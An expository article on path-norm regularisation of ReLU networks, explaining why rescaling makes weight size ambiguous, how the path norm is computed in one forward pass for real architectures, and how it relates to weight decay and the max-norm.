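# Path-norm regularisation of neural networks

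## Why the size of a ReLU network's weights is ambiguous

Path-norm regularisation is a technique for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, and training changes the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Regularisation is any pressure towards simpler functions added during training, most often a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. Here the penalty is the path norm, which is calculated by multiplying the weights along each route from an input to an output and combining the products into a single number. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) introduced this measure for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. More obvious measures of weight size are ambiguous in these networks, because the same function can have small weights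 or very large ones.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

The simplest architecture arranges its units in layers. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in an image. Every unit in the next layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, usually adds a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation. The numbers that come out feed the layer after that. Units in the last layer skip the activation, and their outputs are the network's scores, one for each possible answer. The layers in between are the hidden layers. If the matrix W₁ holds the weights into the first layer, W₂ those into the second, and so on up to depth d, then the network without biases computes

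f(x) = W_d σ(W_{d−1} σ(… σ(W₁x))),

where σ is the activation, acting on each number separately.

The ReLU is the activation σ(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It is non-negatively homogeneous, meaning that σ(cz) = cσ(z) for any c ≥ 0. For example, σ(10 · 7) = 70 = 10σ(7), and σ(10 · (−3)) = 0 = 10σ(−3). The property fails for negative c, since σ(−7) = 0 while −σ(7) = −7. The S-shaped sigmoid used in older networks lacks the property even for positive c, because it levels off and doubling a large input barely changes its output.

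Suppose a hidden ReLU has incoming weights of 3 and 4 and an outgoing weight of 2 to a single output. For the input (1, 1), the ReLU outputs 3 + 4 = 7, and the network outputs 2 × 7 = 14. If we multiply both incoming weights by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the ReLU outputs 30 + 40 = 70, and the network still outputs 0.2 × 70 = 14. The output stays the same for every other input too, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and the smaller outgoing weight cancels that factor.

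Neuron rescaling multiplies a hidden unit's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by a number c > 0 and divides its outgoing weights by c. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, call two networks rescaling equivalent if a sequence of such steps turns one into the other. Each hidden unit has its own c, so a network with a thousand hidden units has a thousand factors that can be set independently without changing its predictions.

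### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

The size of a network's weights matters to theorists because of a puzzle about its generalisation gap, which is its test error minus its training error. Training error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. A network that only memorised its training examples would have a training error of zero but do no better than guessing on new ones, which is why Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, describes the gap as the difference between memorising and learning.

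The classical explanation of the gap rests on capacity, the ability of a class of functions to fit arbitrary data. If a class is flexible enough, some function in it will fit the training examples by luck. The traditional proxy for a neural network's capacity is its number of weights. Neyshabur gives the simplest version of the argument. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a network with n weights has finitely many possible settings, and the chance that at least one of them fits the training examples by luck grows with their number. With 32 bits per weight and m training examples, this limits the gap to roughly √(32 · n · ln 2 / m).

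For a network with 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images, the limit is about 27. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is vacuous.

That network is a real one, a small version of the Inception image classifier that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random. Both times it classified every training image correctly. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on true labels, with no regularisation of the kinds they tested, and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is about what guessing gives. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 14 percentage points to about 90 with the same number of weights, so the number of weights cannot explain the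 difference.

A couple of years earlier, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) had studied the problem in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* by varying the size of the network. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with each image shrunk to 100 pixels. Thirty-two hidden units, or 3,520 weights, were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as they added more units, although on the classical view the extra units should only have added capacity and so raised it. In a smaller experiment with 2,000 training images, they replaced five per cent of the labels at random to provoke overfitting, and bigger networks still did better on the test set.

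Counting parameters can also understate a family's capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number, α, but infinite capacity by the standard measure.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the behaviour of large networks is not strange, because much simpler models behave the same way. For example, a polynomial of very high degree will fit a straight line when the data lie on one, provided the penalty on its coefficients is heavier for higher powers. Wilson thinks that long-standing theory covers such cases and that nobody needs to rethink generalisation. But he agrees with the people he criticises that parameter counting is a poor proxy for a model's complexity.

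### Size in place of number

A better candidate, the size of the weights, was already available from linear models, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the sum of the squared weights is small, a small change in the input can only produce a small change in the prediction, however many inputs there are, so the model cannot fit arbitrary labels. Neyshabur and colleagues recall in their 2015 paper that the size of the weights alone limits the capacity of such models, even with infinitely many inputs, as long as the inputs are bounded. Peter Bartlett had extended a version of this to networks of sigmoid units in 1998, with a guarantee that depended on the size of the weights at each unit and not on the number of units.

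There are several ways to measure the size of a network's weights. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay, probably the most common regulariser, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the squared Frobenius norm. The max-norm, or per-unit norm, is the largest norm of any single unit's incoming weights.

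To turn any of these into a statement about the generalisation gap, theorists need a measure of capacity that depends on the size of the weights, and they usually use Rademacher complexity. A fair coin toss assigns +1 or −1 to each training example. For each set of signs, we find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with them and record the average agreement. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of this value over repeated sets of tosses. A class that can reproduce any string of signs scores 1, and a class that contains a single function scores 0. Low Rademacher complexity guarantees a small gap.

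The score is close to 1 for the full class of functions that a large network can express. Zhang and colleagues infer this from their random-label experiment, which is nearly the same test. The guarantee is therefore useless unless one narrows the class, for example to networks whose weights have a norm below some limit, and it then depends on the choice of norm.

These guarantees also depend on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network scores a picture of a cat 4 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and lower for everything else, its margin on that picture is 1.5. Multiplying the weights and biases of the final layer by 10 multiplies every score and margin by 10 but doesn't change the predicted label. Large weights therefore tell us little unless we also know the margins, and guarantees of this family divide the complexity by the margin.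 Neuron rescaling is different because it doesn't change even the scores.

### What rescaling does to the measures

A ReLU network can compute the same function with weights of different sizes. For example, all three rows of the table describe the same function as the unit with incoming weights 3 and 4 and outgoing weight 2.

| Factor c | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Output for input (1, 1) | Squared Frobenius norm | Max-norm |
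|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 20 | 14 | 400.25 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 2 | 14 | 29 | 5 |
| 10 | 30 and 40 | 0.2 | 14 | 2,500.04 | 50 |

The squared Frobenius norm of this network's weights is 25c² + 4/c², which has a minimum of 20 at c ≈ 0.63. The norm grows without bound as c increases or approaches zero, but the network still computes the same function, so its training error, its test error and the gap between them do not change. A difference in Frobenius norm between two networks may therefore come from the functions they compute or only from how their weights are scaled, and the norm alone is not enough to determine which.

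Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, distinguish between penalising the squared norm during training and using it to explain why one trained network generalises better than another. The penalty often improves test performance despite the ambiguity, though the improvement can be slight. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, weight decay raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%. The norm is a weak basis for explaining generalisation, however, because it can be made arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. Even so, Cheng and colleagues found the plain norm informative in some settings, such as networks that had all trained with weight decay, when they paired it with a measure of how sensitive the training error is to small changes in the weights.

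The ambiguity also affects formal guarantees. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, study PAC-Bayes bounds on the test error of a network with one hidden ReLU, w₂ max(w₁x, 0). For such a bound, the theorist fixes a probability distribution over weights before seeing any data, and the bound gets worse the further the distribution after training is from it. Rescaling the hidden unit by λ leaves the predictor unchanged, but for large λ this distance grows in proportion to λ², which makes the bound useless.

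Rescaling does not change the function a network computes, but it can change where further training ends up. According to *Path-conditioned training* (2026), gradient descent can optimise and generalise arbitrarily poorly when it starts from badly unbalanced weights, with some units' incoming weights huge and others' tiny.

Rescaling is only one of many changes to the weights that preserve the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues others. The most familiar is swapping two hidden units together with all their connections, which leaves every sum of squares unchanged because it only reorders the weights. Other redundancies do affect the norms. Two hidden units with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel each other and contribute nothing to the output, yet every norm of the weights counts them, including the path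 norm. A measure that ignores rescaling describes the function better than one that does not, but it can still differ between networks that compute the same function.

### The question of 2015

After their experiments with network size, Neyshabur and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the training procedure itself favoured networks of low complexity, and that this complexity might be some kind of norm. Their analogy was a network with one hidden layer and no activation, which multiplies two matrices. Limiting its hidden units limits the rank of the product. Researchers had found that they could instead allow any number of hidden units and control the size of the entries, often with better results. Neyshabur and colleagues thought that ReLU networks were perhaps similar, and that the right object to study might be an infinitely wide network with small weights.

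The 2015 paper made this precise by asking which norms of the weights, if any, can on their own limit a network's capacity when the number of units is unbounded or even infinite. Neyshabur and colleagues considered a family of norms that includes weight decay's and the max-norm as special cases. For each norm, they looked at its minimum over all weight settings that compute a given function. Taking the minimum removes the ambiguity, because rescaled versions of a network compute the same function and so get the same value. For per-unit norms, the minimum led them to the path norm, which has an explicit formula. In the small example, the weights along the two routes from input to output have products 3 · 2 = 6 and 4 · 2 = 8. After rescaling by 10, the products are still 30 · 0.2 = 6 and 40 · 0.2 = 8, because the factor c cancels within each one. The paper also argues intuitively that if only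 tiny weights lead out of a unit, the weights leading into it hardly matter.

The 2015 results concern the whole class of networks below a given norm, which bears on a more recent objection. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that many explanations of deep learning call a trained network "simple" because its norm is low, with no theorem connecting the individual network's norm to its generalisation gap. A limit on the capacity of the class would supply a connection, but it might not be strong enough to account for real networks. Zhang and colleagues doubted that it was in 2016, writing that the 2015 results did not seem to explain what they observed.

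The number of paths through a network grows exponentially with depth, so computing the path norm, which sums over all of them, takes some care. Anyone using it also has to decide whether it is worth using given weight decay and the other weight penalties, and whether to train with it through the update steps or through an extra term in the loss. Theorists have used the path norm to bound the test error of deep networks and to work out how quickly two-layer networks improve with more data. Experiments are needed to tell whether it can identify which trained networks generalise best. The path vector, which is the full list of products, has also been used to compare networks, prune them and certify their behaviour.

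## Computing the path norm

A path runs through a network from an input to an output, one edge per step, and its path product is the product of the weights on those edges. The path vector lists the products of all the paths. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur and colleagues wrote it π(w), with w standing for all the weights together. Later papers mostly write Φ(w) and call it the path-lifting. The ℓp path norm is the usual ℓp norm of this vector:

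‖Φ(w)‖_p = ( Σ over paths of Π over edges e on the path of |w_e|^p )^(1/p).

The ℓ1 path norm is the sum of the absolute values of the products of weights along each input-output path, and the ℓ2 path norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of these products.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs A and B, one output and no biases. The incoming weights are 1 and 2 for A, and 3 and −1 for B. The output unit multiplies A by 2 and B by −1. The paths through A have products 1 · 2 = 2 and 2 · 2 = 4, and the paths through B have products 3 · (−1) = −3 and (−1) · (−1) = 1. The path vector is (2, 4, −3, 1), so the ℓ1 path norm is 2 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 10, and the ℓ2 path norm is √(4 + 16 + 9 + 1) = √30, or about 5.48.

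These products also determine the network's output, which is the sum over all paths of each path's product times the input it starts from. A path contributes nothing if it passes through a ReLU that is outputting zero. For the input (1, 1), both ReLUs are on, and the output is 2 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 4.

### Nested sums

Any network of practical size has too many paths to list. In a fully connected network, the number of paths is the product of the sizes of all the layers, including the inputs and outputs. A small image classifier with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 500 units and ten outputs has about two million weights and 3.84 × 10¹² paths. *Path-conditioned training* gives counts for ResNets, which are image classifiers in which some connections skip over layers. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, ResNet-18 has about 2 × 10⁵³ paths, ResNet-34 about 10¹⁰⁰ and ResNet-50 about 3 × 10¹³⁶, although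 ResNet-50 has only 17% more weights than ResNet-34.

Many terms in the sum share weights, so we can factor it. In the small network, both paths through A end with the weight 2, so we can write the ℓ1 norm as 2 · (1 + 2) + 1 · (3 + 1). The same factoring works at every layer of a deeper network. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur and colleagues use it to rewrite the whole expression as nested sums, which a program can evaluate from the inside out.

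To do this, let S(v) be the sum of |path product|^p over all the partial paths that run from an input to the unit v. Set S to 1 at every input. Any partial path into v consists of a partial path into one of the units u that feed v, followed by the edge from u to v. Hence

S(v) = Σ over u of |w(u→v)|^p · S(u).

After the last layer, we add up S over the output units and take the p-th root. Each weight of a fully connected network takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the classifier above needs about two million of each instead of trillions of path products. For the small network the calculation looks like this:

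| | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S(A) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| S(B) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| S(output) | 2 · 3 + 1 · 4 = 10 | 4 · 5 + 1 · 10 = 30 |
| Path norm | 10 | √30 ≈ 5.48 |

### One forward pass

Nobody has to write special code for this recursion, because the network already performs it. If we replace every weight w by |w|^p and feed in an input made entirely of ones, each unit adds up exactly the terms of S(v). The ReLUs have no effect, since no number in the calculation is negative. Writing f with the subscript |w|^p for the network with the altered weights, and 1 for the all-ones input,

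‖Φ(w)‖_p = ( sum of the outputs of f_{|w|^p}(1) )^(1/p).

The absolute values are essential because they prevent paths with opposite signs from cancelling. With its original weights, the small network outputs 4 for an all-ones input, where the path with product −3 cancels part of the other paths' contribution.

The ℓ2 version of this formula appeared without proof in two benchmark papers from 2020, for fully connected networks without biases. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) proved it in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* and extended it to most components of modern image classifiers. The same pass also counts paths when every weight is set to 1, because every path product is then 1 and the ℓ1 path norm equals the number of paths. The ResNet figures above come from this calculation.

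One way to test an implementation is to compare its result with that of an algorithm described by Gonon and colleagues. The algorithm goes through the hidden units in order, divides each unit's incoming weights by their ℓp norm and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same number. These rescalings change neither the function nor the path vector. At the end, the path norm of a network with one output is the ℓp norm of the weights into the output unit. In the small network with p = 1, the incoming weights of A have norm 3 and those of B have norm 4. The output weights become 2 · 3 = 6 and −1 · 4 = −4, and their ℓ1 norm is 10, as expected.

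For a tiny network, one can also write out the whole path vector. Verbockhaven (2026), in *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network*, gives the formula Φ(w) = S exp(B log|w|), with the functions applied to each entry separately. The matrix B has a row for each path and a column for each weight, with a 1 wherever the path uses the weight, and the diagonal matrix S restores the signs. For the path with product −3, the row of B picks out log 3 and log 1, the exponential of their sum is 3, and S adds the minus sign. The formula works only if every weight is non-zero. Verbockhaven provides a Python module for feed-forward networks, but the vector is too long to compute for large ones.

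### Different exponents

Some papers use a mixed path norm, in which the exponent changes partway through the calculation. Its two versions serve different purposes.

One version changes the exponent between layers. For networks with a single hidden layer, Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) considered a measure that takes the ℓp norm of each hidden unit's incoming weights and the ℓ1 norm of the output weights. With p = 2, the incoming weights in the small network have norm √5 at A and √10 at B, so the total is 2 · √5 + 1 · √10, or about 7.63. In the recursion, we take the square root at each hidden unit rather than at the end, then multiply by the absolute values of the output weights without squaring them. Rescaling A by c multiplies √5 by c and divides the output weight 2 by c, so the total stays the same.

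The other version, which Gonon and colleagues introduced, matters for networks with several outputs. It takes the ℓq norm of the paths that end at each output and then the ℓr norm of the results. Suppose that the small network had another output, with weights 1 and 1. The paths to that output would have products 1, 2, 3 and −1, with an ℓ1 norm of 7. The ordinary ℓ1 path norm is the sum over both outputs, 10 + 7 = 17, whereas the mixed norm with q = 1 and r = ∞ is the larger of the two, 10. The mixed norm is the natural choice for limiting how much any one output can change. If no input changes by more than 0.1, neither output can change by more than 0.1 · 10 = 1. The mixed norm can be computed with the same forward pass, by taking the q-th root of each output separately and then the ℓr norm of the roots.

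### Real architectures

The 2015 definition covers any network whose connections contain no loops, so in principle it does not require layers. Gonon and colleagues added a way to treat the standard components of image classifiers as units and weights in such a network. The architectures they cover include ResNets, VGG networks, U-Nets, Inception, AlexNet and the versions of MobileNet that use ReLUs.

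*Biases.* Neyshabur and colleagues suggested treating a bias as a weight from an extra input that always equals 1, so each bias starts its own paths. If A had a bias of −1, there would be a fifth path with product −1 · 2 = −2, and the ℓ1 path norm would rise from 10 to 12. In the forward pass, we replace each bias b by |b|^p and change nothing else. A bias on an output unit is a path with only one factor. Some papers leave these out, so numbers from different sources may not be comparable.

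A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer directly to a later one, so it acts as an edge with weight 1. Paths can then have different lengths, but the recursion still works as long as it processes each unit after the units that feed it. A direct edge of weight 1 from an input to the output of the small network would add a path with product 1 and raise the ℓ1 norm by 1.

*Convolutions.* A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so it is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the others repeat. The path norm counts a shared weight on every edge where it occurs, and the forward pass does this automatically. The all-ones input must have the same shape as a real image because the number of paths depends on the image size.

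An average-pooling unit replaces a window of K numbers with their mean, so each incoming edge has weight 1/K. Software does not usually store these weights as parameters, so a program that raises "all the parameters" to the power p leaves them unchanged. This is correct for p = 1, but for p = 2 the edges of a 2 × 2 window keep weight 1/4 when they should have 1/16. The standard ResNets end by averaging over 49 positions, so the mistake makes their ℓ2 path norm about seven times too large.

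*Batch normalisation.* During training, a batch-normalisation layer standardises each unit's values using the mean and spread of the current batch of examples. Once training is over, it uses a stored mean μ and standard deviation s, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The result is an ordinary weight and bias:

z → (γ/s) · z + (β − γμ/s).

We have to replace the layer with this weight and bias before taking any powers. For example, with γ = 2, s = 4, μ = 3 and β = 1, the layer computes 0.5z − 0.5, so the ℓ2 calculation should use 0.25z + 0.25. A program that squares γ and β but keeps the stored statistics computes 4 · (z − 3)/4 + 1 = z − 2. This is negative at z = 1, so the next ReLU outputs zero and the total omits every path through the unit.

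If the layer before the batch normalisation has its own biases, keeping the two layers separate counts two bias paths, while merging them adds the biases first and may let them cancel. The merged network can then have a smaller path norm, even though it computes the same function. Many convolutional networks leave out the earlier bias, and for them the two methods agree.

### Max-pooling

The one-pass formula fails for networks with max-pooling, because a max-pooling unit passes on only the largest number in its window, while the path vector includes the paths through every input in the window. For example, if two paths with product 1 meet at a max-pooling unit, the pass gives 1, but the ℓ1 path norm is 2. Gonon and colleagues use a counterexample with the same numbers.

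Replacing the maximum with a sum over the window corrects the path-norm calculation. An average would introduce an incorrect factor of 1/K, where K is the number of inputs in the window. The same replacement works for units that pick out the second-largest or k-th largest input.

ResNets have a single max-pooling layer, with nine inputs per window. If we forget the repair, the ℓ1 path norm comes out too small by a factor of up to nine and the ℓ2 path norm by a factor of up to three. These factors are modest next to the size of the norms, so the error is easy to miss.

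The repair gives the correct value of the norm, but one can fairly object that the norm counts every path through such a unit, when only one in nine is active for any particular image. Gonon and colleagues acknowledge that this may make guarantees based on the path norm K times too loose.

### What the path norm does not cover

The path norm is meaningful because rescaling a unit leaves the function unchanged, which requires the activation to be homogeneous. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, has this property, and the same forward pass computes its path norm. GELU and SiLU, two smooth approximations of the ReLU, do not. One can still compute the path norm of a network that uses them, but rescaling a unit then changes the function without changing the norm. *Path-conditioned training* notes that both activations are close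 to the ReLU for inputs far from zero, so rescaling approximately preserves the function. This may be good enough for a heuristic, but not for proving a theorem.

Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax is not homogeneous either, but we can treat it as part of the loss and compute the path norm of the network that produces the scores.

Attention, the central component of the transformers behind large language models, is a more serious gap. An attention layer multiplies its inputs by coefficients that it calculates from those inputs, so its output is not a sum of fixed path products that the ReLUs switch on or off. Gonon and colleagues name attention as the notable exception to their framework, and no extension to attention seems to have appeared since.

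Work on related guarantees for transformers has used operator norms, which measure the most a matrix can stretch a vector, rather than path norms. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses them to limit how much each block can enlarge the numbers passing through it. The attention coefficients for each position sum to 1, so the averaging step cannot enlarge anything, and only the norms of the surrounding weight matrices enter the limit. The resulting bound is usable, but it treats each matrix as a whole and contains no path products.

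### Overflow

The ℓ1 path norm of a deep network can exceed the largest number that 32-bit floating point can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Gonon and colleagues report that the calculation overflowed for every pretrained ResNet they tried with 34 or more layers. For p = 2, the calculation accumulates squares, so it overflows when the norm itself reaches about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The simplest remedy is to switch to 64-bit numbers, which raises the limit to about 10³⁰⁸. A program can also store the logarithms of the running sums.

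### Other quantities with the same name

Some papers use the name "path norm" for something else. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, use "path-norm bound" for a limit on the largest absolute value of any weight or bias in the network. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, test a measure called "path.norm" as a predictor of generalisation. For their convolutional networks, it is the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, so their results for it are not evidence about the path norm. They say that exact path norms are intractable at scale, but this is wrong for networks of this kind, because the one-pass formula computes them.

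To see the difference in the small network, suppose we rescale A by 10, so that its incoming weights become 10 and 20 and its outgoing weight becomes 0.2.

| Quantity | Original weights | After rescaling A by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 path norm | 10 | 10 |
| Largest absolute weight | 3 | 20 |
| Sum of log Frobenius norms | 2.16 | 3.14 |

The path norm's invariance to rescaling is a good test for unfamiliar code, provided that we rescale one unit and not a whole layer. Multiplying all of the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing all of the second layer's by 10 also leaves the sum of log Frobenius norms unchanged, so code that computes that sum instead of the path norm would pass.

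## Choosing between the path norm, weight decay and other weight penalties

Rescaling one unit is a good test of path-norm code because it leaves every entry of the path vector unchanged. Weight decay, the max-norm and products of layer norms do change. They are still closely related to the path norm, because training pushes these penalties down and their minimum over all rescalings doesn't depend on the scaling. For the max-norm, this minimum is a root of the path norm. For weight decay in a network with one hidden layer, it is twice a mixed path norm. In deeper networks, weight decay and the path norm penalise functions differently.

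### Proof that rescaling leaves the path norm unchanged

Suppose we rescale a hidden unit v by c, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. The network has no loops, so a path visits v at most once. If a path misses v, none of its weights change. If it passes through v, it uses one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factors c and 1/c cancel and the product of its weights stays the same. They also cancel on a path that starts from v's bias, since it uses the bias and one outgoing weight. No path ends at v, because v is hidden.

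Every entry of Φ(w) therefore keeps its value, and so does anything we calculate from Φ(w), including the ℓ1, ℓ2 and mixed path norms. Rescaling several units one after another also leaves Φ(w) unchanged, because each step does.

The squared Frobenius norm changes when a hidden unit is rescaled. For the small network from the previous section, it is 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 20. Multiplying the incoming weights of hidden unit A by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises it to 10² + 20² + 9 + 1 + 0.2² + 1 = 511.04, while the ℓ1 path norm stays at 10.

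The path norm does change when the function is scaled. Doubling every weight in the small network multiplies its output by 4 and raises the path norm from 10 to 40. A norm on the weights would only double, so the word "norm" is a little loose here, as *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) acknowledges in a footnote.

### The path norm as the smallest max-norm

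Since rescaling can make the max-norm as large as we like, the informative number is the smallest value it can take. For a layered network with d layers of weights and one output, Neyshabur and colleagues state in *Path-SGD* that

‖Φ(w)‖_p = min over rescalings of w of (max-norm)^d,

where the max-norm uses the same exponent p as the path norm. Finding the minimum looks like a search over one factor for every hidden unit, but a single forward pass gives the answer.

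We can prove this with the running sums S(v) from the previous section. Suppose every unit's incoming weights have norm at most μ. Then S(v) is at most μ^p after the first layer, μ^(2p) after the second and μ^(dp) at the output, so the path norm is at most μ^d. This bound holds for every rescaled version of the network, and rescaling doesn't change the path norm, so no version can have a max-norm below the d-th root of the path norm.

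We can reach that value by starting with the normalising algorithm from the previous section, which leaves the whole path norm in the output unit's weights. We then shift the scale back through the layers until every unit has the same norm, which must be the d-th root of the path norm.

In the small network with p = 1, the max-norm is 4, and 4² = 16 is well above the path norm of 10. Multiplying A's incoming weights by √10/3 and B's by √10/4 balances the network:

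| Unit | Original incoming weights | ℓ1 norm | Balanced incoming weights | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1.05 and 2.11 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| B | 3 and −1 | 4 | 2.37 and −0.79 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| Output | 2 and −1 | 3 | 1.90 and −1.26 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |

The square of √10 is 10, as the formula requires.

The formula holds only when the network has a single output and all its paths have the same length. With several outputs, the right-hand side becomes the largest path norm of any one output, not the sum over outputs. The two-output version of the small network has a total ℓ1 path norm of 17, but its smallest max-norm is still √10 because the larger of its two outputs' path norms is 10. Skip connections break the formula because they create paths of different lengths. Adding an edge of weight 1 from an input straight to the output raises the path norm to 11, but the smallest max-norm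 is then about 3.70, whose square is 13.7. Neyshabur and colleagues regard the path norm as the more refined measure in such cases.

Experiments had found the max-norm very effective in ReLU networks, which made it a reasonable starting point for the path norm even though it depends only on the unit with the largest norm. One suggested reason for its effectiveness is that these networks can always be rebalanced until all hidden units have the same norm, so the largest norm describes every unit.

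Capping the norm of each unit's incoming weights also limits the path norm, but the limit may be loose. In a ten-layer network, a cap of 3 only guarantees a path norm of at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

### Products of layer norms

A related measure multiplies together the largest incoming norm from each layer. With p = 1, this product limits how much a change in the inputs can change the output, as the path norm does. The running-sum argument, with a separate μ for each layer, proves that the path norm never exceeds the product. The two are equal after a suitable rescaling.

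In the small network, the layer norms are 4 and 3, so their product is 12, compared with a path norm of 10. If every input changes by at most 0.1, the product bounds the change in the output by 1.2, and the path norm bounds it by 1. After we scale A by 10, the layer norms are 30 and 1.2, and the product's bound rises to 3.6, although the function is the same.

The product of layer norms can be larger than the path norm by any factor. For example, a network with one input, one output and two hidden units could have an incoming weight of M and an outgoing weight of 0 on the first hidden unit, and the reverse on the second. Both path products are zero, so the path norm is zero and the network outputs zero for every input. But both layer norms are M, so their product is M². Gonon and colleagues use an example with the same behaviour. The product is too large because it multiplies the largest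 norm in each layer, even when no path connects the two large weights. Rescaling can bring the product as close to zero as we like, but we would have to know to do it.

The inequality was first known for layered networks with one output and no biases. Gonon and colleagues extended it to networks with skip connections, biases and several outputs. They multiplied the units' norms along each path and took the largest product, because such networks may have no layers to multiply over. They proved that the mixed path norm is also at most this product.

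How the path norm compares with a product of layer norms depends on which layer norm we multiply. Many papers use the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. No row of a matrix can be longer than its spectral norm, so for a network with one output, the ℓ2 path norm is at most the product of spectral norms. The ℓ1 path norm can exceed that product. If 100 inputs feed one hidden unit through weights of 0.1, and its outgoing weight is 1, the product of spectral norms is 1 and the ℓ1 path norm is 10. The product of spectral norms limits the effect of an input change whose Euclidean length is bounded, while the ℓ1 path norm limits the effect when the change to each input is bounded.

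Products of layer norms also let us limit each layer separately, and they extend to attention layers, for which nobody has defined a path norm. For a trained ReLU network, the ℓ1 path norm is better than the product of ℓ1 layer norms, since it is never larger and takes one forward pass to compute.

### Weight decay in two-layer networks

Let a hidden unit j have incoming weights w_j and an outgoing weight a_j to a single output. Its contribution to the squared Frobenius norm is ‖w_j‖₂² + a_j², which becomes c²‖w_j‖₂² + a_j²/c² after rescaling by c. For any two numbers x and y, (x − y)² ≥ 0 and so x² + y² ≥ 2xy. This is the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, and here it gives

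c²‖w_j‖₂² + a_j²/c² ≥ 2|a_j| · ‖w_j‖₂.

The right-hand side does not contain c. The two sides are equal when c² = |a_j|/‖w_j‖₂, which makes the incoming and outgoing weights equally large. Summing over hidden units, the least squared Frobenius norm over all rescalings is 2 Σ|a_j| · ‖w_j‖₂. In the small network:

| Unit | Squared weights, as given | Best c | Least squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
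| A | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0.95 | 2 · 2 · √5 ≈ 8.94 |
| B | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0.56 | 2 · 1 · √10 ≈ 6.32 |
| Total | 20 | | 15.27 |

Unit A was already almost balanced, so nearly all of the reduction comes from B. Half of 15.27 is 7.63, which is the mixed path norm from the previous section (ℓ2 over the inputs and ℓ1 over the hidden units).

Suppose we train by minimising the loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. Balancing an unbalanced unit lowers this penalty without changing the loss, so every minimum is balanced and its penalty is exactly λ times the mixed path norm. The two penalties therefore select the same functions. Neyshabur and colleagues published this argument in 2014 and used it again in the 2015 paper.

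Decaying the two layers at different nonzero rates changes only the overall strength of the penalty. With penalties λ₁‖w_j‖₂² and λ₂a_j², the same algebra gives a least value of 2√(λ₁λ₂) · |a_j| · ‖w_j‖₂ over all rescalings of neuron j. If we decay only one layer, λ₁λ₂ is zero, and rescaling can drive the penalty towards zero without changing the function.

Weight decay's sum of squares turns into a sum of absolute values. Penalties on absolute values tend to set coefficients to exactly zero, whereas squared penalties usually only shrink them. Here the penalty has one term per hidden unit, so it can remove whole units. *PathProx* (2022) remarks that this sparsity is not obvious from a cursory look at the weight-decay objective.

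The result also connects weight decay to convex neural networks, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2005. A convex neural network has an infinite hidden layer, with one ReLU for every possible vector of incoming weights of length at most 1. These weights are fixed, so training chooses only the output weights, under an ℓ1 penalty. With n training examples and one output, some best solution always uses at most n + 1 of the hidden units. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that an ordinary network with more than n hidden units, trained with weight decay, has the same minimum as the infinite one. Widening it cannot lower the minimum, and the mixed path norm limits the choice of function.

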